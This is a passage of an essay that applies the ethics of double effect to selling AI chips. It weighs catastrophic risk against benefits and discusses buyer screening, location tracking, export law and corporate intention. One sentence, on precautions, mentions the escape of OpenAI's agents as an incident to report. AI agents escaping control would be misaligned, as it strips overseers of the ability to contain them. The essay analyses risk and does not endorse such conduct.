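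These are individual views, and surveys give a lower range. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5%, but the question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives and permanently loses control of its future. Both are old by the standards of AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since someone could want to slow down because of a 1% risk.

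Even without Huang's 0%, these estimates differ by a factor of more than 25. In the worked example, a tenfold difference was enough to change whether a sale passed. Two people who disagree only about the estimate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the sale.

The estimates also cover all AI, so we need a way to estimate from them the risk added by one sale. The simplest is to give each sale a share of the risk equal to its share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose B's million chips provide 1% of that power, which is another invented number.

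| Overall chance of catastrophe | Added risk of the sale | Expected deaths | Compared with break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38 in a million | 304,000 | 30 times too high |
| 5% | 500 in a million | 4 million | 400 times too high |
| 10% | 1,000 in a million | 8 million | 800 times too high |

By this method, the sale is far from justified, even using the superforecasters' estimate. But the method is crude, and a seller could object to it in two ways.

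One objection is that the benefits are much larger than 10,000 lives. If 1% of the world's AI computing power is worth 10,000 lives, all of it is worth only a million. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and an enthusiast might expect AI to prevent a large share of those deaths by curing diseases. To offset a 5% risk of catastrophe, the benefits of AI as a whole would need to be worth 400 million lives. That is a lot to expect, but not absurd if the benefits continue for decades.

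The other objection is that a single sale adds much less than its share of the risk. A rival might have sold B the chips anyway, or chips might matter less to AI progress than people assume.

### If a rival would sell anyway

Douglas points out that in real cases somebody else may produce the dangerous thing whatever the scientist decides. The scientist then replaces one gamble with another. For this reason, the added risk of a sale is the difference between the risk with the sale and the risk without it.

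If another company would certainly sell B equally good chips on the same day, the first company's sale adds no risk. But it adds no medical benefits either, because B would have done the same work with the other company's chips.

If a rival would probably fill the order anyway, the seller's contributions to the benefit and to the expected loss shrink by the same proportion. The argument that "someone else would sell them" therefore makes the decision less important, but it can't justify a sale that does more harm than good. The sale that adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 has benefits worth 10,000 lives and an expected loss of 80,000. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would fill the whole order, the seller's own contribution falls to 1,000 lives of benefit and 8,000 of expected loss, so the expected loss is still eight times the benefit.

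The argument that a rival would make the sale anyway is stronger if the rival's sale would be more dangerous. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who has a family to support and opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will advance the research faster. Williams thought George might still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But George would do some good by taking the job, since the research would go more slowly, and a careful chip seller could make a similar case for staying in the market.

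Such a seller would actually have to be more careful than its rivals. If it sold B the same chips on the same terms and asked as few questions, the world would gain nothing from it making the sale instead of a rival. Huang's argument that Chinese developers would otherwise turn to Huawei depends partly on a different benefit, American influence, and supporting it requires evidence that this influence would make a catastrophe less likely.

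A rival also probably couldn't replace the whole sale. If rival chipmakers have already sold everything they can produce, they can supply B only by selling less to another customer. B would also have to adapt its software, and Huang told Patel that moving a model to other hardware is hard. He can't easily argue that customers are reluctant to leave NVIDIA and also that they would lose nothing by leaving.

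The argument that rivals would fill the order anyway has a further problem when every seller uses it. Three companies might each be right that the other two would fill its orders, while together they supply all the chips. None could reduce the danger much by refusing alone, but each could support a rule that bound all three. A company that uses this argument therefore has a reason to welcome such a rule.

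### Do chips still drive the danger?

Sellers have some support for the view that chips matter less than people assume. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

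If AI progress comes mostly from better algorithms, a developer that misses out on some chips may soon catch up by other means. The sale would then add less risk than the chips' share of the world's computing power suggests.

However, better algorithms also make each chip more dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips can do next year what would take 60,000 today. A seller can't take chips back when the algorithms improve, so it has to consider what the chips will be able to do over their whole working lives.

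A rough calculation shows why this matters for customer C, the buyer in a rival state. At 40% of their top speed, about 30,000 H200s would take a hundred days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained roughly 10,000 H200s each, enough to do the same work in about ten months. The companies would also need Anthropic's algorithms, which they may not have. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The figure is also bad news for sellers, because smaller orders may become dangerous.

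Progress in algorithms also depends on chips, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improvements are useful only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Such progress would seem to come from algorithms alone, but it would be worth little to anyone without the chips.

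Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to separate the two contributions:

$$\text{software progress} \;\propto\; L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If B's order gave it 10% more computing power for research, its software would improve about 4% faster. After a year, B would be roughly two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The exponents are uncertain, but the effect of an order this large is unlikely to be zero.

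In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of developers' computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI extremely quickly. If that estimate is right, how B uses its chips matters a great deal, as well as how many it has.

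Sales may therefore add risk mostly by making dangerous models arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for them. Suppose that one more year of preparation would reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that B's order makes dangerous models arrive a day sooner. The added risk is then 0.01/365, or about 27 in a million, and the expected loss is about 220,000 lives. The benefits would also arrive a day sooner, but only about 170,000 people die in the world each day, so even an AI that prevented every death would not make up for the loss.

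This result depends heavily on the guess about preparation. If an extra year reduced the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be about 11,000 lives, close to the 10,000 at which the original sale broke even. Some people also think a delay would be wasted or would let a less careful developer take the lead. A seller who agrees has a much better case, but must argue for that view rather than just point out that algorithms matter.

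### Expected value, thresholds and special caution

The calculations so far weigh a harm by multiplying its size by its probability. The proportionality condition doesn't require this, and there are other ways to interpret it.

Douglas offers expected value as a starting point, observing that everyone should care how good or bad the possible outcomes are and how likely they are. Governments and companies already use it to make decisions about power stations and mines. It is also compatible with double effect, since Douglas suggests we could give extra weight to harms the agent intends. A chip seller would then count a merely foreseen catastrophe at its ordinary expected value and weigh an intended one much more heavily.

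The most serious objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes could dominate every decision. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has a positive expected value. Someone could similarly invent a far-fetched story in which selling a games console ends the world, and demand that the seller stop.

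This objection is weaker if the harm has a limit. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 0.008 lives, which almost any useful sale can outweigh. But if we also count the people who would never be born, and 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in future, as Bostrom has suggested, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, which cancels all the benefits of the sale to B. A seller can reasonably refuse to base its decisions on such numbers, but that doesn't justify ignoring a 1 in 100,000 risk to people who are alive now.

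Douglas also notes that we may have no good evidence for the probabilities, and that people tend to misjudge them in ways that suit their interests. A company that calculates the risk of its own sales has an obvious motive to underestimate it. Douglas proposes treating expected value as an imperfect guide and sometimes having a committee of experts calculate it. He leaves open whether the objections to expected value succeed.

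Under another interpretation, risks below a threshold probability do not count. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating probabilities under 1 in 10,000 as zero, since that is about the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six will die in the next twenty-four hours, and he does not worry about it. A threshold solves the problem of the mugger and resembles how most of us treat small risks. It would also allow both sales in the worked example, including the one with an expected loss of 80,000 lives.

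Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) what is wrong with ignoring every risk below some threshold. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each reactor has a thousand parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day, there will soon be a disaster. The risks from chip sales can add up in the same way, since a thousand independent sales that each add a risk of 1 in 100,000 together add a risk of almost 1%. A company could also get any order under the threshold by splitting it into smaller ones. Applying the threshold to a whole year's sales would prevent this, but a large seller's total risk for the year might well be too high to ignore.

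A third interpretation gives catastrophes more weight than their expected value would. Douglas imagines a discovery that is equally likely to be used well, with a value of 100, or badly, with a value of −100. Publishing it has the same expected value as not publishing it, but many people would think it right not to publish. A risk of extinction gives extra reason for caution because nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

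If we count each death in a catastrophe ten times, the break-even risk for the sale to B falls from 1.25 in a million to 0.125 in a million, so an added risk of 1 in a million is now too high to justify the sale. A critic will ask why the weight should be ten and not two or a thousand. The cautious seller also gives up benefits worth 10,000 lives to avoid an expected loss of 8,000, and the people who would have benefited may object. Refusing to sell can also carry a risk of catastrophe, for instance if B would have used the chips to make its models safer, and the extra weight then counts against both options.

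Expected value and special caution give different results only within a limited range of risks. With a weight of ten, that range is an added risk of between 0.125 and 1.25 in a million. If the added risk is anywhere near the figures in the table above, the sale is unjustified on both interpretations, unless its benefits are far larger than 10,000 lives. The threshold is the least suitable of the three interpretations for a chip company, because it fails when someone takes the same small risk many times.

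### Which benefits count?

The worked example expressed every benefit in lives, which implies that enough small benefits, such as better video games, could make up for a death. Some writers on business ethics reject this. Manuel Velasquez and F. Neil Brady argued in 1997 that double effect allows a company to sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives.

This rule has some intuitive appeal. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks while millions of people watch a World Cup match. Most of us think the station should interrupt the broadcast to free him, however many viewers that disappoints. Small pleasures don't seem to add up to a reason for leaving someone in agony, let alone for letting someone die.

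Under Velasquez and Brady's rule, a chip seller could count drug discovery and CT scanners as benefits, but not casino machines. The lives saved would still have to be enough to justify the risk, but the seller could no longer rely on the sheer number of uses for its chips.

Lawrence Masek's *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics* (2000) objects that the rule would forbid selling many common products, such as cars and alcohol. Masek uses the example of an imaginary drug called Virilium to conclude that a company may sell a potentially fatal product that saves no lives, as long as it warns consumers about the danger. He adds that free markets are often the best way to compare a product's good and bad effects. If adults know that a drug might kill them and still think it worth the price, the company has some evidence that the benefits are proportionate.

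In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Question of Constraints*, Tully (2005) objects that if the consumer's informed choice makes the sale permissible, the doctrine no longer constrains the company's decision at all. Masek replied in 2006 that Tully had misread him, and that the doctrine still rules out some sales of products with potentially fatal side effects.

Even if Masek's argument is right about drugs, it does not apply to chips, because it depends on the buyer being the person at risk. Someone who takes Virilium can read the label and decide whether to risk their own life. B can also read a warning about accelerators, and has issued such warnings itself, but most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not B's staff or customers, and a warning gives them no way to refuse the risk.

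Markets do little to protect people who might be harmed by a product they didn't buy. Masek mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules in 1982, after which the manufacturer replaced them with caplets that were harder to tamper with. He thinks if it had sold both, the capsules would probably not have made a profit. Customers would have chosen the safer product because they were the ones who might be poisoned. If a chipmaker offered B a slower accelerator that was safer for everyone else, B would have much less reason to choose it, especially if its competitors bought the faster one. The price B is willing to pay for chips doesn't account for the harm they might do to others.

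A lack of consent can't be enough to forbid a sale, or nobody could sell cars. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk of being run over. But most pedestrians also ride in cars or buses, eat food that came by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that we may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars roughly meet this test in countries with driving licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance.

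Hansson's test requires a seller to show that the people it puts at risk can expect to gain from the arrangement, which is more demanding than showing that the total gains are large. It is hard to say whether AI chips meet this test. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may benefit from a better malaria drug developed with AI, as may the farmer's children. But the largest gains so far have gone to the companies and their shareholders, while extinction would affect everyone equally, and no insurer could compensate the victims.

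### Does profit count?

Profit is a real benefit that pays for pensions and research into the next product, but it is easy to count twice. The seller's revenue is money the buyer has given up, so anyone who has counted everything the buyer gains from the chips should subtract the price before adding that revenue.

Even a large profit justifies only a very small risk of extinction. US government agencies value the prevention of one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At a round $10 million per life, a profit of $10 billion is worth 1,000 lives, which would balance an added 1 in 8 million risk of killing all 8 billion people. Someone who dislikes putting a price on lives will probably think this is too generous to the seller.

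Profit matters most when a seller argues that a rival would make the sale anyway. The medicines B develops and the dangers it poses would then be nearly the same whoever supplies the chips, so the seller's main gain from going ahead is money for its own shareholders. That may be a good enough reason to compete for an ordinary order, but it is a weak reason to take part in something the seller believes is too dangerous.

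The doctrine may also prevent a seller from counting benefits that it doesn't aim at. In Mangan's formulation, the agent must intend the good effect. A company that cares only about revenue intends the revenue, but under the failure test it doesn't intend a malaria drug, because its plan would succeed without one. If the company uses this test to show that it doesn't intend a catastrophe, it may therefore be unable to count cures as the good effect that justifies the sale.

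A seller that wants repeat orders can partly claim to intend the benefits of its sales, because its plan depends on customers doing useful work. But work that is useful to a paying customer may not be good for the world. An advertising system that sells more casino games would serve the seller's plan as well as a vaccine would. A seller that cites the vaccine to justify the risk should be able to point to something it does differently because it wants a vaccine to be developed.

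## What precautions does double effect require of a seller?

A sale can do more good than harm and still be wrong if the seller could easily have made it safer. Uniacke's driver must sound the horn even though the doctrine permits the swerve. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made this duty to take precautions a condition of double effect, and two Norwegian researchers later based a version of the doctrine for companies on it.

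### Walzer's second intention

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer worried that the traditional doctrine excuses too much. Once a soldier aims at a military target, only the proportionality condition protects the civilians nearby, and Walzer considered it a weak constraint. He therefore required a double intention. The soldier must aim at the good effect and also aim to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, even when doing so is worse for him.

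One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards and his comrades threw bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding, but in one village civilians were sheltering in some of the cellars, so the men shouted down first. The warning gave any Germans below a chance to come out shooting, and Walzer thought the men were right to take that risk.

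He also set a rough limit on the risks soldiers must accept. They need not take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. *Responsibility in world business* (Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, 2004) describes a case near this limit. During the Second World War, saboteurs at Rjukan in Norway attacked a ferry carrying heavy water for the Germans. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian civilians. The saboteurs could not warn the passengers without making the Germans suspicious.

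In most chip sales, the seller can ask the buyer some questions without losing the sale. If the questions do end the sale, the seller has probably learned something about the buyer.

### The doctrine rebuilt for companies

The version that Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen propose assumes that a company pursues legitimate objectives by legitimate means. It then sets five conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

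1. The company assesses the risks and consults the people affected, both before and during the operation.
2. It does not use the harmful side effects as a means to its objectives.
3. The side effects are proportionate to those objectives.
4. The company takes active measures to prevent or minimize them.
5. It cannot achieve its objectives with fewer side effects or none.

Conditions 2 and 3 come from the traditional doctrine, while the others turn Walzer's demand into things a company must do. It must pay for measures to reduce the harm even when they are costly. It must also try to find out what harm it could cause, though it need not prepare for every freak accident, such as a plane crashing into its factory. Good works elsewhere don't count, so a company that pollutes a river can't make up for it by building a hospital instead of reducing the pollution.

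Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen briefly discuss arms makers, who can foresee that criminals and aggressors will misuse some of their weapons. They conclude that the industry should be the first to welcome restrictions on who may buy and use its products, and complain that it isn't keen on them. They do not discuss AI chips, but their point extends easily to a chip seller.

Consultation is harder to extend to chip sales. A mining company can meet with the villagers it plans to move, but an engineered pandemic could kill people anywhere. A chip seller can't consult everyone at risk, so it would have to rely on governments and independent researchers to speak for them.

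### Checking who the buyer is

A seller needs to know who is buying its chips and who will eventually use them. It needs to check whether customer C, the buyer in a rival state, has links to the armed forces. It also needs to identify the few small buyers like A that misrepresent themselves.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a larger compliance programme. Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, was chief executive again by then. The company created the post of chief compliance officer and a national security team under a vice president for global intelligence. It also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that its products were still where they should be. NVIDIA said the board committee it had set up two weeks earlier, under the director Suzanne Nora Johnson, would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The effect of these appointments will depend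 on whether the new officers can stop a sale that the sales team wants.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 small orders come from front companies for blacklisted buyers, and that a screening check catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest buyers. The check then flags 90 fronts and 999 honest buyers, so only about one flagged order in twelve comes from a front. Refusing all the flagged orders would be unfair, but asking each flagged buyer for more evidence takes little effort. If that evidence exposes the flagged fronts, only the ten that the check missed get through.

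### Tracking where the chips go

Screening at the point of sale does not help if the buyer later resells the chips. To address this, NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers show US export officials which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA will require it for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so customers mainly give up some staff time and privacy.

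The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a message within that time can be at most about 150 kilometres away, as the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by slowing its answer, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

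Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not a university's management school from a missile laboratory across town. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it from abroad.

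NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than some customers link together in a single computer. The company has not said when the requirement will start.

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, so the company can no longer treat diversion in general as a rumour.

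The Act's effect would depend on the method the department chose. Companies might have to install a system that makes each chip signal its location, or they might only have to allow inspections or attest to where the chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, observes that the version a House committee passed in March provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but this point doesn't require any. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

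The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told lawmakers in March that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, says NVIDIA staff privately told him something like "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written record of this, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. If he is right, the company would struggle to meet the fifth condition, because it can't call smuggling unavoidable while leaving a workable precaution unused.

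### Contract terms, support and refusal

A seller can also write precautions into its contracts. NVIDIA's terms already require customers to obey export law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region now have to join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A stricter contract could require buyers to name the final user, get permission before reselling and allow surprise visits. Such terms lose the seller some sales, and they achieve little unless the seller enforces them.

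If a customer breaks the terms, the seller can stop sending engineers, spare parts and new software. Losing the engineers' help could hurt a large customer, but a smuggler with a few hundred chips never had that help and would hardly notice. The seller can't easily switch off chips it has already delivered, and NVIDIA has opposed building in a "kill switch" because hackers might find and use it.

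The most expensive precaution is to refuse the sale. In a chapter of Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen's book, the business ethicist Patricia Werhane compares two American companies that disagreed about whether to do business in China. In 1992 Levi Strauss adopted rules for its business partners that banned forced labour and the hiring of children under 14, and sent auditors to check. The next year its chief executive, Robert Haas, overruled his executive committee and began to withdraw from China over human rights. Motorola stayed, trained its Chinese workers, paid for rural schooling and argued that a good example would do more than a boycott. In 1998 Levi Strauss announced that it would expand in China again and try to hold its partners there to its rules.

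Werhane thinks staying and leaving both carried a moral risk, since neither company could know which would do more good. A chip seller has the same difficulty, but it can't recall chips once they have reached a weapons laboratory, whereas a company can close a jeans factory that turns out to be a mistake.

NVIDIA bore a real cost when it stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but it may have stopped to reduce the danger, because Washington was about to intervene, or because Chinese buyers had become unreliable. Only the aim of reducing the danger would show the second intention that Walzer asks for.

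### Chips in Russian weapons

American courts have considered what precautions chipmakers owe to strangers. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed suits in Dallas against Intel, Texas Instruments, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics over five Russian missile and drone attacks. Brewer (2025), in *Ukrainian Civilians Say Intel, TI Parts Used In Russian Missiles*, reports their claim that the companies had negligently let their products reach the Russian military.

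The plaintiffs in effect accused the companies of deliberate ignorance, not of wanting to arm Russia. They argued that the companies knew, or should have known, that some customers were passing chips on. At a hearing in May 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer said that export law requires sellers to know their customers and look for red flags (Curriden, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*, 2026). When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone could know what ordinary care was, the lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense."

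The companies replied that their products were lawful and that nobody had shown how the chips got into the weapons. The plaintiffs had said in their complaint that investigators found chips from many manufacturers in Russian missiles. Texas Instruments' lawyer said this undermined the claim that these four companies' chips had been used in these attacks. Intel's lawyer added that federal export law barred claims under state law.

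On 1 July 2026, Fitzwater dismissed the case. According to Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, he rejected Intel's argument about federal law but held that the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation. The plaintiffs had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the injuries would not have happened without it.

The ruling doesn't show that the companies were careful. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has caused no injury, but has still failed to take care. Precautions have to come before the harm, when nobody knows where each chip will end up. An AI catastrophe would probably be even harder to trace to one seller's chips, and there might be no court left to hear the case. Fear of lawsuits is therefore unlikely to make sellers careful enough.

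Still, the companies' defence has some moral force. Many of the parts in missiles are cheap and widely available, so if one maker had checked its buyers, Russia might just have gone to another supplier. Data-centre accelerators are easier to control, because a background check that would be far too expensive for a two-dollar chip adds almost nothing to the price of an H200.

### Chosen ignorance

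If a seller is responsible under double effect for the harms it foresees, it might decide that it is safer to foresee as little as possible, for instance by selling through distributors and never asking who their customers are.

Monge and Hsieh reply that a company's choice to remain ignorant itself shows some foresight. People don't usually avoid a fact unless they suspect what it is. For example, a parent who always avoids opening a teenager's wardrobe probably has some idea of what is inside.

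US law applies a similar principle. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a French firm's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. For ignorance to count as knowledge under the Court's test, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

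The moral threshold for investigating a customer should be lower than "highly probable" when the possible harm is enormous. A seller who thinks there is a 5% chance that a customer is buying for a missile programme has a good reason to find out. In Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen's version of double effect, the duty to investigate doesn't depend on suspicion, so it also covers a seller who has never thought about what the customer might do with the goods.

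A seller that chooses ignorance so it can keep selling intends that ignorance, but this doesn't show that it intends the harm. Some ignorance is also legitimate because it protects privacy. A hospital wouldn't want a chipmaker to inspect its patients' scans, and a cloud provider has good reasons to keep its customers' work private. One way to distinguish these motives is to offer the seller a check that reveals a diverted chip without revealing anyone's data. A seller that cares only about privacy should have little objection to it.

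### How much cost must a seller bear?

Walzer's limit was meant for soldiers and suits companies badly. A soldier's mission may be necessary to save other people, but a company can usually do without a sale that is profitable only without reasonable precautions. Under Walzer's limit, a company could reject any expensive precaution by saying that it would make its sales too costly to repeat.

Judge Learned Hand offered a more exact test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. A person is negligent if

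$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and that a sale adds a one-in-a-million chance of it. A precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would prevent $10 million of expected damage, so the seller should take it if it costs less. If the sale adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, the same precaution is worth $10 billion, which could be the entire profit.

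Under Hand's formula, a dollar lost by the seller counts the same as a dollar lost by a victim. Walzer asks for more, because he expects soldiers to accept danger to protect people who have not chosen to be in a battle. His view seems right for chips too, since the seller collects the profit while strangers bear most of the risk. It doesn't specify how much cost a seller must accept, but a company that takes only free or compulsory precautions has accepted little.

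A seller that takes precautions may lose orders to one that doesn't, which gives sellers another reason to welcome rules that bind them all. NVIDIA, which lobbied against an earlier export bill, now says Congress should limit which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern. Supporting such limits is close to what Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen ask of arms makers.

### When the buyer has nothing to hide

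These precautions mostly protect against buyers who lie, but customer B, the frontier developer, has no need to lie. Its identity and the locations of its data centres are public knowledge, and it uses the chips for the legal purpose it stated. Even if Fleet Intelligence worked perfectly, it would not reduce the danger from B's next model.

Useful precautions would have to concern how B trains and tests its models. The seller could require outside testing before a very large training run, ask B to report incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, or deliver a large order in stages.

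A White House accord might make this easier. In September 2026, technology companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, NVIDIA and five other signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to a schedule. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

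NVIDIA makes its own AI models, but it probably adds far more to the risk through the chips it sells. If its new team and auditor look only at its own models, they will miss most of the danger. The other companies' auditors may be more useful to NVIDIA, which could ask to see what B's auditor finds before filling B's next large order.

A critic might reply that a chipmaker should not supervise AI laboratories. NVIDIA invests in several of them, so it could use safety conditions to favour the ones it owns shares in. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen also worry about companies taking over the work of governments, but they reject "We are only here to do business" as an excuse for ignoring the harm a company contributes to. NVIDIA could avoid much of the conflict of interest by applying the same published conditions to every developer and letting outsiders judge whether each had met them.

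Even good conditions might not reduce the risk enough. If a sale adds thirty times as much risk as its benefits can justify, a precaution that halves the risk still leaves fifteen times as much as they can justify. The seller would then have to find much stronger precautions, delay the order or refuse it. Waiting for B's auditor to report would be a modest start, but the accord sets no deadline for the auditors.

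## Is a company's intention a sound basis for judging its sales?

A seller who relies on double effect assumes that a company has intentions, that others can judge them fairly, and that those intentions help determine whether a sale is permissible. Philosophers have challenged all three assumptions.

### Can a company intend anything?

Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the view that some organised groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that an agent needs something like beliefs and goals, and the ability to pursue the goals in light of the beliefs. Even a thermostat meets these conditions. A company collects information, sets targets and acts on them, and economists explain its behaviour by treating it as an agent that maximises expected profit. List argues that if we can't explain companies' behaviour without treating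 them as agents, we have good reason to think they are agents.

To be responsible for what it does, an agent must also be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. List sees no reason why a well-organised company could not meet these conditions.

A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. We can adapt List's example, a court of three judges, to a chip company. Suppose the board will sell to customer C, the buyer in a rival state, only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

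| | Does civilian work explain the order? | Is C free of military links? | Can the company track the chips? | Should it sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question and follows the answers, the company sells even though every director thinks it shouldn't. The reasoning behind the sale seems to belong to the company and not to any director.

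Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that this overlooks strategic voting. Members vote strategically, so they control what the group concludes and are responsible for it. In the example, Director 1 could foresee the result and block the sale by voting no on military links. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also denies that such voting results show that there is a group agent that can't be reduced to its members.

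Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, accepts that groups can be agents but doubts that a large company is one. Engineers at Volkswagen, directed by managers, built devices that made diesel cars seem cleaner during emissions tests. Most of the company's employees were doing other jobs, such as fitting windscreens or serving lunch, and knew nothing about it. Strudler compares them to the enslaved crew of a pirate ship, who are scrubbing the deck when three pirates decide to turn south. It would be odd to say that everyone on board turned the ship, since only the pirates did. If "Volkswagen" means only the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them, and if it means all the employees, most of the people blamed had no part in the fraud.

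List could answer that an action can belong to a whole without belonging to each part. For example, a person can wave even though no single muscle does. This limited point seems right to me, but we can apply double effect without settling the dispute. If Strudler is right, we can ask what the managers who approved the sale intended. We would then use the doctrine to judge them instead of the company, and they could still fail its conditions.

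### Whose reasoning counts?

A company's intention is harder to identify when people inside the company want different things. Suppose a salesman knows that C's orders make sense only because the armed forces will use the chips, and he is counting on more orders for his bonus. The executive who approves the sale believes C's claim that the chips are for civilian work. The board knows only that sales to C are rising. Under the failure test, the salesman intends the military use and the executive does not.

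According to List, individuals may be answerable for carrying out a group's action, authorising it, or designing the organisation that made it possible. The salesman carried out the sale, the executive authorised it, and the board may have designed the bonus scheme. Separating these roles helps divide the blame but doesn't show what the company intended.

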